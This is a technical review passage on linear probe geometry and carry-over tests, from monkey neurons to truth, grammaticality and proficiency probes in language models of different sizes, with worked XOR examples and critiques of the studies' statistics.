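Suppose a model's input is a square or a circle, in red or blue. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. As in the earlier example of how an XOR can mislead a probe, the average hidden state has a term for each feature and one for their XOR:

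h = s·q₁ + c·q₂ + k·sc·q₃

The three directions are again perpendicular and of length 1, and k is the strength of the XOR term.

When k = 0, the average states for the four combinations of color and shape form the corners of a square. Changing a circle to a square moves the state by 2q₁ in either color, so a shape probe trained on red shapes also works on blue ones. In this arrangement, no hyperplane can separate the XOR of color and shape, which groups red circles with blue squares and red squares with blue circles.

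When k = 1, the averages are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and every labeling of them is separable. But changing a circle to a square now moves the state by 2q₁ + 2q₃ in red and by 2q₁ − 2q₃ in blue. These directions are perpendicular. A difference-of-means probe trained on red shapes has both blue shapes on its boundary, so it classifies them at chance.

If a model assigned each combination its own random vector in a high-dimensional space, the four vectors would be nearly perpendicular and about equally far apart, so they would form an approximate tetrahedron without any learning. A probe trained on all four combinations could then identify shape in new examples of each, even though the model would have no general direction for shape.

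Other cases fall between the square and the tetrahedron. The values in the table are for states that vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, and for a probe with plenty of labels.

| k | Cosine between the two shape directions | XOR accuracy | Shape accuracy, trained on red and tested on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (square) | 1 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 98% | 99.6% |
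| 0.75 | 0.28 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 1 (tetrahedron) | 0 | almost 100% | 50% |

With k = 0.5, a probe can separate every labeling, and the shape direction still carries over almost perfectly. A model can therefore have states that are both high-dimensional and abstract.

### Three measures from neuroscience

Bernardi and colleagues measured the two properties separately in monkeys. Each monkey held down a button and saw one of four images. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. The images did not indicate which set of rules, or context, applied.

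Context, action and reward combine to give eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. Three of these balanced labelings are context, action and reward, and most of the rest have no obvious meaning. Bernardi and colleagues used three measures.

Shattering dimensionality is a linear classifier's average held-out accuracy over all 35 labelings, with training and test trials both drawn from all eight conditions. It is similar to Cover's count of separable labelings, but it allows for noise and counts partly separable labelings in part.

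Cross-condition generalization tests one labeling at a time, which divides the conditions into two groups of four. The classifier trains on three conditions from each group and is tested on the remaining two. The measure averages the results over all 16 ways to choose the two test conditions.

The parallelism score compares directions without training a classifier. It pairs each condition in one group with a condition in the other, takes the four differences between their average states, and scales each to length 1. If the results are v₁ to v₄, then

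parallelism score = max over pairings of (1/6) · Σ vᵢ·vⱼ, summed over the six pairs i < j

The maximum is over all 24 ways of pairing the conditions, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which ones correspond.

A high parallelism score doesn't guarantee that a probe will carry over to new conditions. Suppose shape has the same direction in both colors, but turning a shape blue also moves its state two units toward the circle side. If red squares are at +1 and red circles at −1, blue squares are at −1 and blue circles at −3. A probe trained on red shapes then classifies every blue shape as a circle. Its accuracy on blue shapes is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because it ranks squares above circles. Studies that report only one of these scores can therefore reach different conclusions about the same states.

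Shuffled labels are a poor baseline for carry-over because they remove every relationship between states and conditions. Bernardi and colleagues instead moved each condition's cloud of states to a random position, while keeping the overall spread between conditions and the shape of the noise. Carry-over in these random arrangements is at chance on average, but individual results vary widely. With one training condition and one test condition per class, and little noise, a probe classifies the test conditions perfectly about a fifth of the time by luck. A researcher who trains on one topic and tests on one other topic has only one result, which could be luck, so averaging over many splits matters.

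### High separability and carry-over in the same neurons

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex. Just before each image appeared, shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas. Even so, the directions for the previous trial's context and reward carried over to new conditions in all three. The direction for the previous action carried over only in the prefrontal areas, although a classifier could also decode that action in the hippocampus.

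To test whether a simple geometry could explain both results, the researchers simulated eight conditions at the corners of a box, the three-dimensional version of the flat square, and adjusted its side lengths to match the measured carry-over. In all 100 simulations for each area, shattering dimensionality was lower than in the real recordings. The neurons' activity therefore had directions that carried over, but it also allowed more of the arbitrary labelings to be separated than a perfect box would.

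This result weakens any argument that a model's states must be either abstract or high-dimensional, but not both. A larger model's states could separate more labelings and still be abstract, so evidence of abstraction doesn't rule out that width also contributes to its probe accuracy.

Ordinary decoding accuracy was a poor guide to how well a classifier would generalize to new conditions. After the image appeared, a classifier decoded context in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. In anterior cingulate cortex before the image, decoding accuracy was also about 90%, but cross-condition generalization was about 80%.

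Bernardi and colleagues also linked carry-over to behavior. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalization for context fell significantly in all three areas, while the drop in decoding accuracy was not significant. In the two prefrontal areas, however, generalization fell only slightly more than decoding, by about 0.07 compared with 0.05 to 0.06. The drop in decoding was not significant mainly because its estimates were about three times as noisy.

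Bernardi and colleagues found a clearer contrast in a small artificial network, which they trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. In its last hidden layer, shattering dimensionality was 0.96, so a classifier could decode nearly any grouping of the digits. Only the two groupings the network had learned to report carried over to new conditions significantly better than in a random arrangement.

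### Abstraction as an angle

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, define abstraction as the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts. For shape,

α = u_red·u_blue / (‖u_red‖ · ‖u_blue‖)

where u_red is the mean state of red squares minus that of red circles, and u_blue is the same difference in blue. They show that

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the strength of the XOR component relative to the shape component, both measured as variances. In the earlier example, ν = k². The flat square has α = 1 and the tetrahedron has α = 0.

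One of their propositions links α to carry-over. If a difference-of-means probe trains on red shapes, its error on blue shapes is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α · ‖u_blue‖ / (2σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of blue states along the probe's direction. The formula assumes that the probe's scores are roughly normal and that its boundary is halfway between the two blue classes. It therefore leaves out the kind of shift that made every blue shape look like a circle.

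By the same formula, carry-over can also improve without any change in α. With α = 0.2, accuracy on blue shapes is 66% when ‖u_blue‖ / (2σ) is 2, and 95% when it is 8. A larger model whose classes are farther apart relative to the noise could score much better on new conditions even if its directions are no better aligned.

Recordings from the human hippocampus also show that a linear decoder can carry over between two codes that overlap very little. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded 726 neurons while people chased prey in a simple video game. The ten principal components that explained 71% of the variation in the neurons' maps of the player's own position explained only 12% of the variation in their maps of the prey's position. A linear decoder trained on one position still worked on the other.

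Measuring α directly has the opposite problem, because width can lower the measured value. Errors in estimating the two directions are unrelated, so they pull the cosine toward zero. In the earlier Gaussian model, with N labels in each color, the measured cosine is about

α · s² / (s² + d/N)

With s = 1.5 and 1,000 labels in each color, a concept with a true α of 1 would appear to have an α of 0.81 at a width of 512 and 0.35 at a width of 4,096. To check for this effect, one can estimate the direction twice in the same color from separate examples. If those two estimates also have a cosine of 0.35, the low value comes from too few labels.

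### How training raises α

Yang and colleagues calculated how α changes in a linear network with one hidden layer. Training strengthens the shape, color and XOR components of the hidden states at different rates. Each component grows in proportion to the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets (the outputs the network should produce). If this product is larger for shape than for XOR, the shape component grows faster and α rises. As the network gets better at predicting shape, that growth slows and XOR partly catches up, so α can peak and then fall.

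At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the relative strengths of XOR in the inputs and targets. If either contains no XOR component, α reaches 1. Starting with smaller weights makes the peak higher and longer, but doesn't change the final value.

Adding hidden layers moves the last hidden layer's α closer to that of the targets. If the inputs have an α of 0 and the targets have an α of 0.9, the last hidden layer reaches 0.63 in a network with one hidden layer and 0.86 in a network with eight. Width doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so although larger language models are usually both deeper and wider, in this theory only the added depth would make them more abstract.

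The theory covers networks much simpler than a language model. Its exact solutions are for linear networks with two binary concepts, and its extension to nonlinear networks covers one hidden layer of unlimited width. For the two types of nonlinearity that Yang and colleagues analyzed, the nonlinear step never raises a positive α and usually lowers it. This is consistent with the role of nonlinear features in making XOR readable.

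They tested this prediction on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, using 18 language pairs such as English and Spanish. They removed the nonlinearity from the step just before the hidden state they measured. α rose for all 18 pairs, and probe generalization improved or stayed the same for 17, though accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. In small image networks, α after training also increased with depth, as the theory predicts.

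### A reversal task for Llama and Qwen

Zeng and Wang (2026) adapted the monkeys' task to text in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. Each line of the prompt contained a made-up word such as "baf", the correct response (left or right) and a payoff of $25 or $5. The model had to predict the response to the next word. The task had four words and two hidden contexts, and switching contexts reversed the correct response to every word.

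A model that learns each word separately has to see all four reversed answers, but one that infers the switch can respond correctly to the other words after seeing just one. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first of these other words was significantly above 50%. They tested seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and four Llama 3 models, from 1B to 70B, with 30 sessions each.

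They joined the hidden states from all the intermediate layers and kept enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance. They then calculated decoding accuracy, cross-condition generalization and the parallelism score for the same kind of eight conditions and 35 labelings. As a baseline for decoding, they shuffled the labels. For the other two measures, they shuffled the coordinates separately for each condition, which preserves each condition's values but destroys any direction the conditions share.

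The table shows the results for context, just before the model read the next word and just after.

| Measure | Before the word, no inference | Before the word, inference | After the word, no inference | After the word, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| Cross-condition generalization | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

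All three measures were significantly higher in sessions with inference, but the improvement didn't extend to every variable. For example, after the word, the correct response became easier to decode but its directions became less parallel.

Generalization scores after the word are hard to interpret because they can be expected to fall below 0.5 in some cases. Suppose the states encoded only the current word. When the test set contains "baf" in one context, the training set usually contains "baf" in the other context, with the opposite label, so the probe mislabels it. The probe would score 0 in 12 of the 16 splits and 0.5 in the other four, for an average of 0.125. This effect probably explains why generalization for context was 0.29 in the lower layers, which mainly encode the word.

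Another of Zeng and Wang's analyses avoids this problem. They trained a probe to distinguish the contexts using one pair of words and tested it on a different pair. Accuracy was 0.850 in sessions with inference and 0.754 in sessions without it. Since the words were meaningless and their roles changed from session to session, the probe couldn't rely on ordinary word meanings.

The difference between sessions with and without inference could also partly reflect other differences between large and small models, because Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from all 11 models and larger models showed inference much more often. Within the sessions with inference, Zeng and Wang also found that context geometry was less abstract on error trials than on correct trials, which is harder to attribute to model size.

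### Changing the geometry through training

Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves a model's width unchanged. Zeng and Wang trained the same models to predict responses and payoffs in new examples of the task, then tested them with words absent from that training. After fine-tuning, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Decoding accuracy for context rose from 0.750 to 0.869, cross-condition generalization from 0.591 to 0.666, and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638.

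They also trained the models on geometry alone, with no text prediction. The training objective, GeoStruct, rewards parallel directions for context, response and payoff. It raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first inference trial from 45% to 63%. Applying it only to the lower layers had little effect on behavior. Applying it to the middle layers raised accuracy by 17 points, and applying it to the higher layers raised accuracy by 21.

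This suggests that the geometry contributes to inference, but GeoStruct also uses the true context of every trial, so the models may have improved simply because they learned to identify the context. Comparing GeoStruct with training that makes context easier to decode, without making its directions parallel, could distinguish between these explanations.

Zeng and Wang reported both behavior and geometry by model size, but only behavior was strongly related to size. The table shows rank correlations across the 11 models.

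| Measure | Correlation with model size | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with inference | 0.89 | below 0.001 |
| Context generalization, after the word | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Context parallelism, after the word | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Context generalization, before the word | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Context parallelism, before the word | 0.66 | 0.028 |

The four geometry trends are all positive, but only one is significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for four tests. With 11 models, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study also didn't match the number of dimensions across models, and any difference in effective dimension could affect the comparison. The results are consistent with larger models encoding context more abstractly, but they are weak evidence for it.

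### The choice of conditions and shared cues

A direction that carries over between some conditions may fail between others, so a test supports a claim of abstraction only for the conditions the researcher chose. In the shape example, training a probe on red shapes and testing it on blue ones doesn't show whether the direction carries over to green shapes or to photographs of square objects. The same limit applies to probes for truth and grammaticality, which researchers have tested across topics, sentence types and languages.

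The test conditions are also new only to the probe. The monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' study had practiced every condition many times, and a language model has probably been trained on text similar to that in most test sets. Bernardi and colleagues considered carry-over between familiar conditions a reasonable proxy for behavior in new situations, but acknowledged that it might not always be.

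A cue that accompanies the concept in every condition will carry over as well as the concept itself. If the squares are larger than the circles in both colors, a probe for size can classify the shapes perfectly in each color, with an α of 1. Similarly, true statements might contain more familiar word combinations than false ones on every topic. Adding topics wouldn't expose this cue. The researcher would need conditions that separate familiarity from truth, such as false statements with familiar wording and true ones with unusual wording.

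### Decodable directions and directions the model uses

Even a direction that carries over everywhere may have no effect on the model's output. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the hidden state and observe what happens, as Hernandez and Andreas did when they removed a subspace from BERT's states. Elazar and colleagues, whose work *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* summarizes, removed the direction that a probe had found. If ŵ is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it gives

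h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

If removing ŵ lowers performance much more than removing random directions does, this suggests that the model uses something along ŵ. A small drop is harder to interpret because the same information may also lie along other directions. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing one direction therefore can't show whether the model depends on the information. Training a new probe on the altered states would show whether the concept is still decodable.

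Small technical errors can also undermine the test. A probe trained on standardized coordinates has a different direction in the original space, so the researcher has to divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation before removing the direction. *Refit the Probe* found a mismatch at the last layer of a Pythia model, where the software returned states after a final normalization step but the intervention changed them before it.

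Another approach is steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state and checks whether the output changes as expected. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best directions for probing and steering in three models from different families. They used a range of directions given by

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance within classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction has the same kind of tilt as logistic regression's. When λ is large, it approaches the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

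In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe direction was. Tilting away from the difference of means helps a probe ignore other features, but adding the tilted direction to a state doesn't reproduce the average difference between the classes. A very accurate probe's direction can therefore work poorly for changing the model's behavior.

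*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a larger gap for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answers, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

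The most effective steering direction may also depend on context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) calculated the direction that most promoted a concept in each of eight neutral contexts. In most models, the directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine below 0.2, and they kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment when transferred to another context. A single shared direction might still work reasonably well in every context without being the best in any. But a high α for a probe's directions doesn't imply that the model uses the same direction for the concept across contexts.

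## What carry-over tests show in smaller and larger language models

The claim that truth directions carry over better in larger models dates from 2023, when Marks and Tegmark compared three sizes of Llama-2. They plotted the hidden states for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" along the top two principal components. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe trained on one kind would label the other backward. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along the same direction.

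A truth direction may not show up in a plot of two components if it lies outside them, so the 7B plot is weak evidence that the smaller model has none. Probes are a better test. In a comment on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one of the two researchers reported that probes trained on one set of statements also seemed to work better on other sets in larger Llama-2 models, from 7B to 70B.

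The post's own experiments used only Llama-2-13B-chat, but they covered 18 datasets, from city locations to film reviews. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. That standard is easy to meet on hard datasets. If the best probe is 62% accurate on two-choice questions, random guessing, at 50%, reaches 81% of its accuracy.

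### Truth across negation

Marks and Tegmark suggested that a truth probe might reverse because a model may encode how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France, as well as whether a statement is true. The two features agree in "Paris is in France" but disagree in "Paris is not in France". Llama-2-70B's own probabilities show a similar reversal. Their correlation with truth was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

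The XOR formula from the two earlier examples applies here too. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 without "not" and −1 with it. Association is then the product tn, and the average hidden state is

h = a·t·q₁ + b·tn·q₂

where a and b are the strengths of truth and association, and the two directions are perpendicular as before. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements therefore outputs t(a² − b²) on negated ones. It works on them if truth is the stronger feature and gets them backward if association is stronger. When there is little noise, a small change in the balance can move AUROC from near 0 to near 1.

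Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran this test on eight Llama models. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, including cities, animals and inventors, and tested them on negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Width | Layer probed | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
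| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8,192 | 33 | 6 |

The chat or instruction-trained versions of the three smaller models passed the same number of topics as the base versions.

Llama-2-7B passed no topics and Llama-3.1-8B passed four. Both models have the same width and number of layers (32), so width and depth can't explain the gap. Llama-3.1-8B also did as well as the wider Llama-2-13B. The two 70B models also share a width, but they differed by only one topic, which means little. Differences in training probably explain the gap between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama 3.1 differs from Llama 2 in its data, vocabulary and much else, so the comparison can't identify which change mattered.

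Memorization can't explain the successes either. The test statements negate the training statements, so the facts are the same but the labels are reversed. A probe that had memorized which cities and countries go together would mislabel the negated statements, so if a wide model made memorizing easier, it should score worse on this test.

The 0.5 threshold is low, however, because a random direction has an even chance of exceeding it on any one topic. If the topics were independent, a random direction would pass at least four of the six about a third of the time, and all six once in 64 tries. Passing none would be as unlikely as passing all six, which suggests that the direction in Llama-2-7B was reversed rather than missing.

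Bao and colleagues also tested the four probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using an ordinary split of the animal statements. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So a width of 4,096 and the Llama architecture don't produce a readable truth direction by themselves, at least on this topic.

### Early layers get negated statements backward

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test for cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, a logistic probe separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same kind of probe had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

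They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses with "not" and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 at layer 7, and both were about 0.33 at layer 12. By layer 16, the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. If these shares stand for b² and a² in the formula above, Yang and colleagues' measure of abstraction, α, is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

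Bao and colleagues probed the base 8B model at layer 12 and the instruction-trained one at layer 13. For each model, they had chosen the layer where true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the spread within each class. This rule suits an ordinary test, but it can select a layer where truth and association are evenly balanced and small differences between topics determine which topics pass. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were perpendicular at layer 12 and the same in later layers.

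The number of topics passed may therefore depend partly on how early each model moves from association to truth. Llama-2-7B might pass more topics a few layers further on. Testing every layer of every model would settle this. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer of four instruction-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the later layers of all four, probes carried over well between plain statements about cities, negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and". The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, is 2,304 wide, so a model can pass the negation test for cities with little more than half the width of Llama-2-7B.

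### Grammaticality in 25 models

The broadest evidence that carry-over improves with size concerns grammar. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* covers 25 base models from five families. The researchers trained difference-of-means probes on the final layer, using 1,600 sentences for each probe, and repeated the training 100 times with different samples.

In the first experiment, the training sentences came from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and the test sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs, with each set testing one point of grammar. A typical pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The probes therefore had to work on sentences from a different source and often on different kinds of error.

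For comparison, the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels. They counted a set as a success if the real probe was significantly more accurate than the shuffled one and beat it by at least five percentage points. With 100 runs of each, even small differences are usually significant, so the five-point margin probably decided most cases. The share of successful sets rose from 13.4% for Pythia-14m to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Every model except Pythia-14m succeeded on at least 27 of the 67 sets.

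Probes can succeed without high accuracy. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English sentences. A modest gain in accuracy can move many sets past the margin required for success, so the success rate makes the effect of model size look larger than accuracy would.

The second experiment directly tested transfer between kinds of error. The researchers trained a probe on each of the 40 BLiMP sets that mark the exact word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, then tested it on all 40. They used states from the word just before the error, the word containing the error, and the final punctuation mark. At the punctuation mark, the share of successful training and test combinations ranged from 7.8% for Pythia-14m to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Model size accounted for 59.0% of the variance between models at the punctuation mark and 51.5% at the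 word containing the error.

Leaving out combinations about the same grammatical phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, lowered the success rate by an average of only 2.2 points at the punctuation mark and 4.1 points at the error. These drops are small because such combinations make up only 212 of the 1,600. They imply that success was about 17 points higher within a phenomenon than between phenomena at the punctuation mark, and about 31 points higher at the error. The accuracy gap was largest in small and medium-sized models. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly every combination succeeded, so its probes must have carried over between most phenomena.

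Another result suggests that different kinds of grammatical error share a direction. The researchers averaged the directions of 26 probes trained on other grammar datasets and removed that average from a new probe's direction. The new probe could no longer identify ungrammatical sentences. Removing the average direction for properties such as plausibility and truth made almost no difference.

They also checked whether the probes were detecting improbable sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. They trained probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, so that probability was a misleading cue to grammaticality. The largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.2 points.

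### Which width explanations remain for grammar

Pythia-14m's hidden states have 128 dimensions and Qwen3-14B's have 5,120, forty times as many, so the extra dimensions could easily have contributed to the rise in accuracy. The study's controls rule out some of the ways they could have done so.

Memorizing the training sentences would not help a probe much on a different benchmark or in detecting a different kind of error. The shuffled labels add little on this point because they only establish chance accuracy for each dataset.

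The word before the error is a more useful control. The model's state at that word is just as wide and comes from the same sentences, but nothing ungrammatical has appeared yet. Probes trained and tested on these states stayed within three points of the shuffled-label probes, so the extra width did not let them score well by using accidental differences between the sentence openings.

This control can't rule out cues in the erroneous word itself. "Dogs likes" is an unusual pair, and a wide network can encode combinations of neighboring words without learning any grammar, as Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks did. The researchers probed no untrained networks, so the results don't show how much of the rise these combinations could explain. Wider states may also keep more information about the whole sentence by the time the model reaches the punctuation mark. Both explanations require the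 wider states to contain more useful signal, not just more coordinates.

The ranking of the models is further evidence against width as the main cause. For a later experiment, the researchers selected the five models with the strongest combined results for success and accuracy: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Their widths range from 2,560 to 4,096. None of the three models with a width of 5,120 was selected, even though one of them, Qwen3-14B, scored 94.0% in the first experiment. Pythia-6.9B wasn't selected either, although it is as wide as three of the five.

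That later experiment trained probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In the Llama models, they did only slightly worse than probes trained on the test language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B their accuracy fell sharply. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B are both 4,096 wide, so width doesn't explain why the direction carries over between languages in one and not the other. The researchers suggest Llama's multilingual training data as the reason.

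Training data could also explain part of the relationship with size. The two smallest models are from Pythia, an older family trained on much less text than Llama 3 or Qwen3. Nine of the 25 models are Pythias, and comparing only those would isolate the effect of size better than comparing all 25. Using only the final layer removes the advantage that larger models get when researchers choose the best of many layers, but some models may encode grammar more clearly in earlier layers.

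### Truth directions on different tasks

Carry-over is much weaker when the task changes as well as the wording. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two others of roughly the same size gave similar results.

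Probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets but usually not from these to biology or mathematics datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions, had a similarity above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

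A cosine just below 0.5 is an angle of a little over 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" is too strong a description. At Qwen2.5-7B's width of 3,584, even a cosine of 0.2 would be 12 times the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions. Estimation error and the tilt of logistic regression can also lower the cosine between probes.

The transfer failures are harder to dismiss. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. They then trained a probe on the seventh dataset but required its direction to be a weighted sum of the other six datasets' directions. This probe still did worse than an unrestricted one, so the other six directions didn't capture everything useful for the seventh dataset.

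Poulis and colleagues found similar limits with tasks that were more alike. Their harder statements about cities required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, compared with 0.57 for a probe trained on the two-city version, which a model can solve without counting. In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

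Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to the originals, yet improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, probes trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the added text, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with instructions to judge correctness. A model may therefore have a fairly general direction for "correct" that appears mainly when it is prompted to make a judgment.

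The failures on counting appeared in all four models, which range from 2 to 9 billion parameters. This is evidence against quick improvement with size, but the range is narrow. The largest models in Bao and colleagues' test are almost eight times as large as the largest of these four.

### Proficiency probes on new collections of essays

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* compares model sizes more clearly, because its three Qwen3 embedding models share an architecture and training data. The researchers trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency, on a scale from beginner to advanced, using 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections. They tested probes on essays from the same collections as the training essays, and also on essays from a collection left out of training.

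The table shows weighted kappa averaged over all the probed layers. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the human ratings. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large errors more than small ones. The table separates linear regression from the other four probes (ordinal regression, logistic regression and two small neural networks) because its results differed.

| Model | Width | Other four probes: familiar collections | Other four probes: new collection | Linear regression: familiar collections | Linear regression: new collection |
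|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.627 | 0.380 | 0.624 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.668 | 0.384 | 0.630 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.671 | 0.379 | 0.531 | 0.248 |

For the other four probes, scores on familiar collections rose with size, while scores on a new collection stayed the same. A study that used only the first test would have reported a better representation of proficiency in larger models. (With the best layer for each probe, the average on a new collection rose slightly, from 0.427 to 0.453. Choosing the best of many layers can produce a small rise like that by itself.)

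Linear regression got much worse on new collections as the models grew, and width is a likely reason. The familiar-collection test used about 4,840 training essays, not many more than the 8B model's 4,096 coordinates. Least squares with little or no penalty does worst when the number of essays is close to the number of coordinates. Across the study's seven embedding models, linear regression had the lowest average of the five probes in all four that were at least 2,560 wide, and in none of the three narrower ones. Someone using only this probe could have concluded that larger models encode proficiency less generally, when the likelier problem was the number of essays.

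The models may still have a general direction for proficiency despite the drop on new collections. A left-out collection often differs from the others in language, essay topics and rating method all at once, and its mix of levels differs too. Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above the intermediate level, compared with more than three-quarters of the essays in one English collection. If a probe ranked a new collection's essays correctly but placed them all one level too high, its kappa would fall even though its direction had carried over. Rank correlations would distinguish this kind of shift from a failure to rank the essays correctly.

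Simple features of the text explain some of the probes' scores. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length reached 0.446 on familiar collections and 0.336 on new ones. The probes beat this baseline by an average of 0.141 on familiar collections and 0.043 on new ones.

### A perfect probe for reasoning type

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* shows that even a perfect probe score can mean little when each class comes from a single source. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one labeled deductive, one inductive and one abductive (choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the reasoning type of held-out problems with 100% accuracy.

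Each type of problem came from a single benchmark, so a probe that identifies the type also identifies the benchmark. The abductive problems had two answer options and the others had four. Accuracy was still nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options wasn't the only cue. One of these benchmarks has science questions and the other has logic puzzles based on a passage, so their topics and vocabulary also differ.

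The researchers then used regression to remove the benchmark, the number of options and the response length from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to chance, about 33.5%. They concluded that format explained all of the separation, but the method itself causes much of this drop. Removing the benchmark makes the average hidden state the same for all three benchmarks, and therefore for all three reasoning types. A linear probe would then fall to about chance even if the model encoded the types. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the length.

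Two further checks, both rough, found little sign of separate reasoning types. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Adding the direction from one type to another fixed 40.0% of the wrong answers tested, while random directions fixed an average of 31.7%, but this test used at most 15 problems.

The experiment therefore does not show whether Qwen3-14B distinguishes the three types. A carry-over test could help answer this. With two benchmarks for each type, a researcher could train the probe on one benchmark of each type and test it on the other three. If the probe had learned to recognize benchmarks rather than types, its accuracy should drop sharply.

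### Weighing the evidence for larger models

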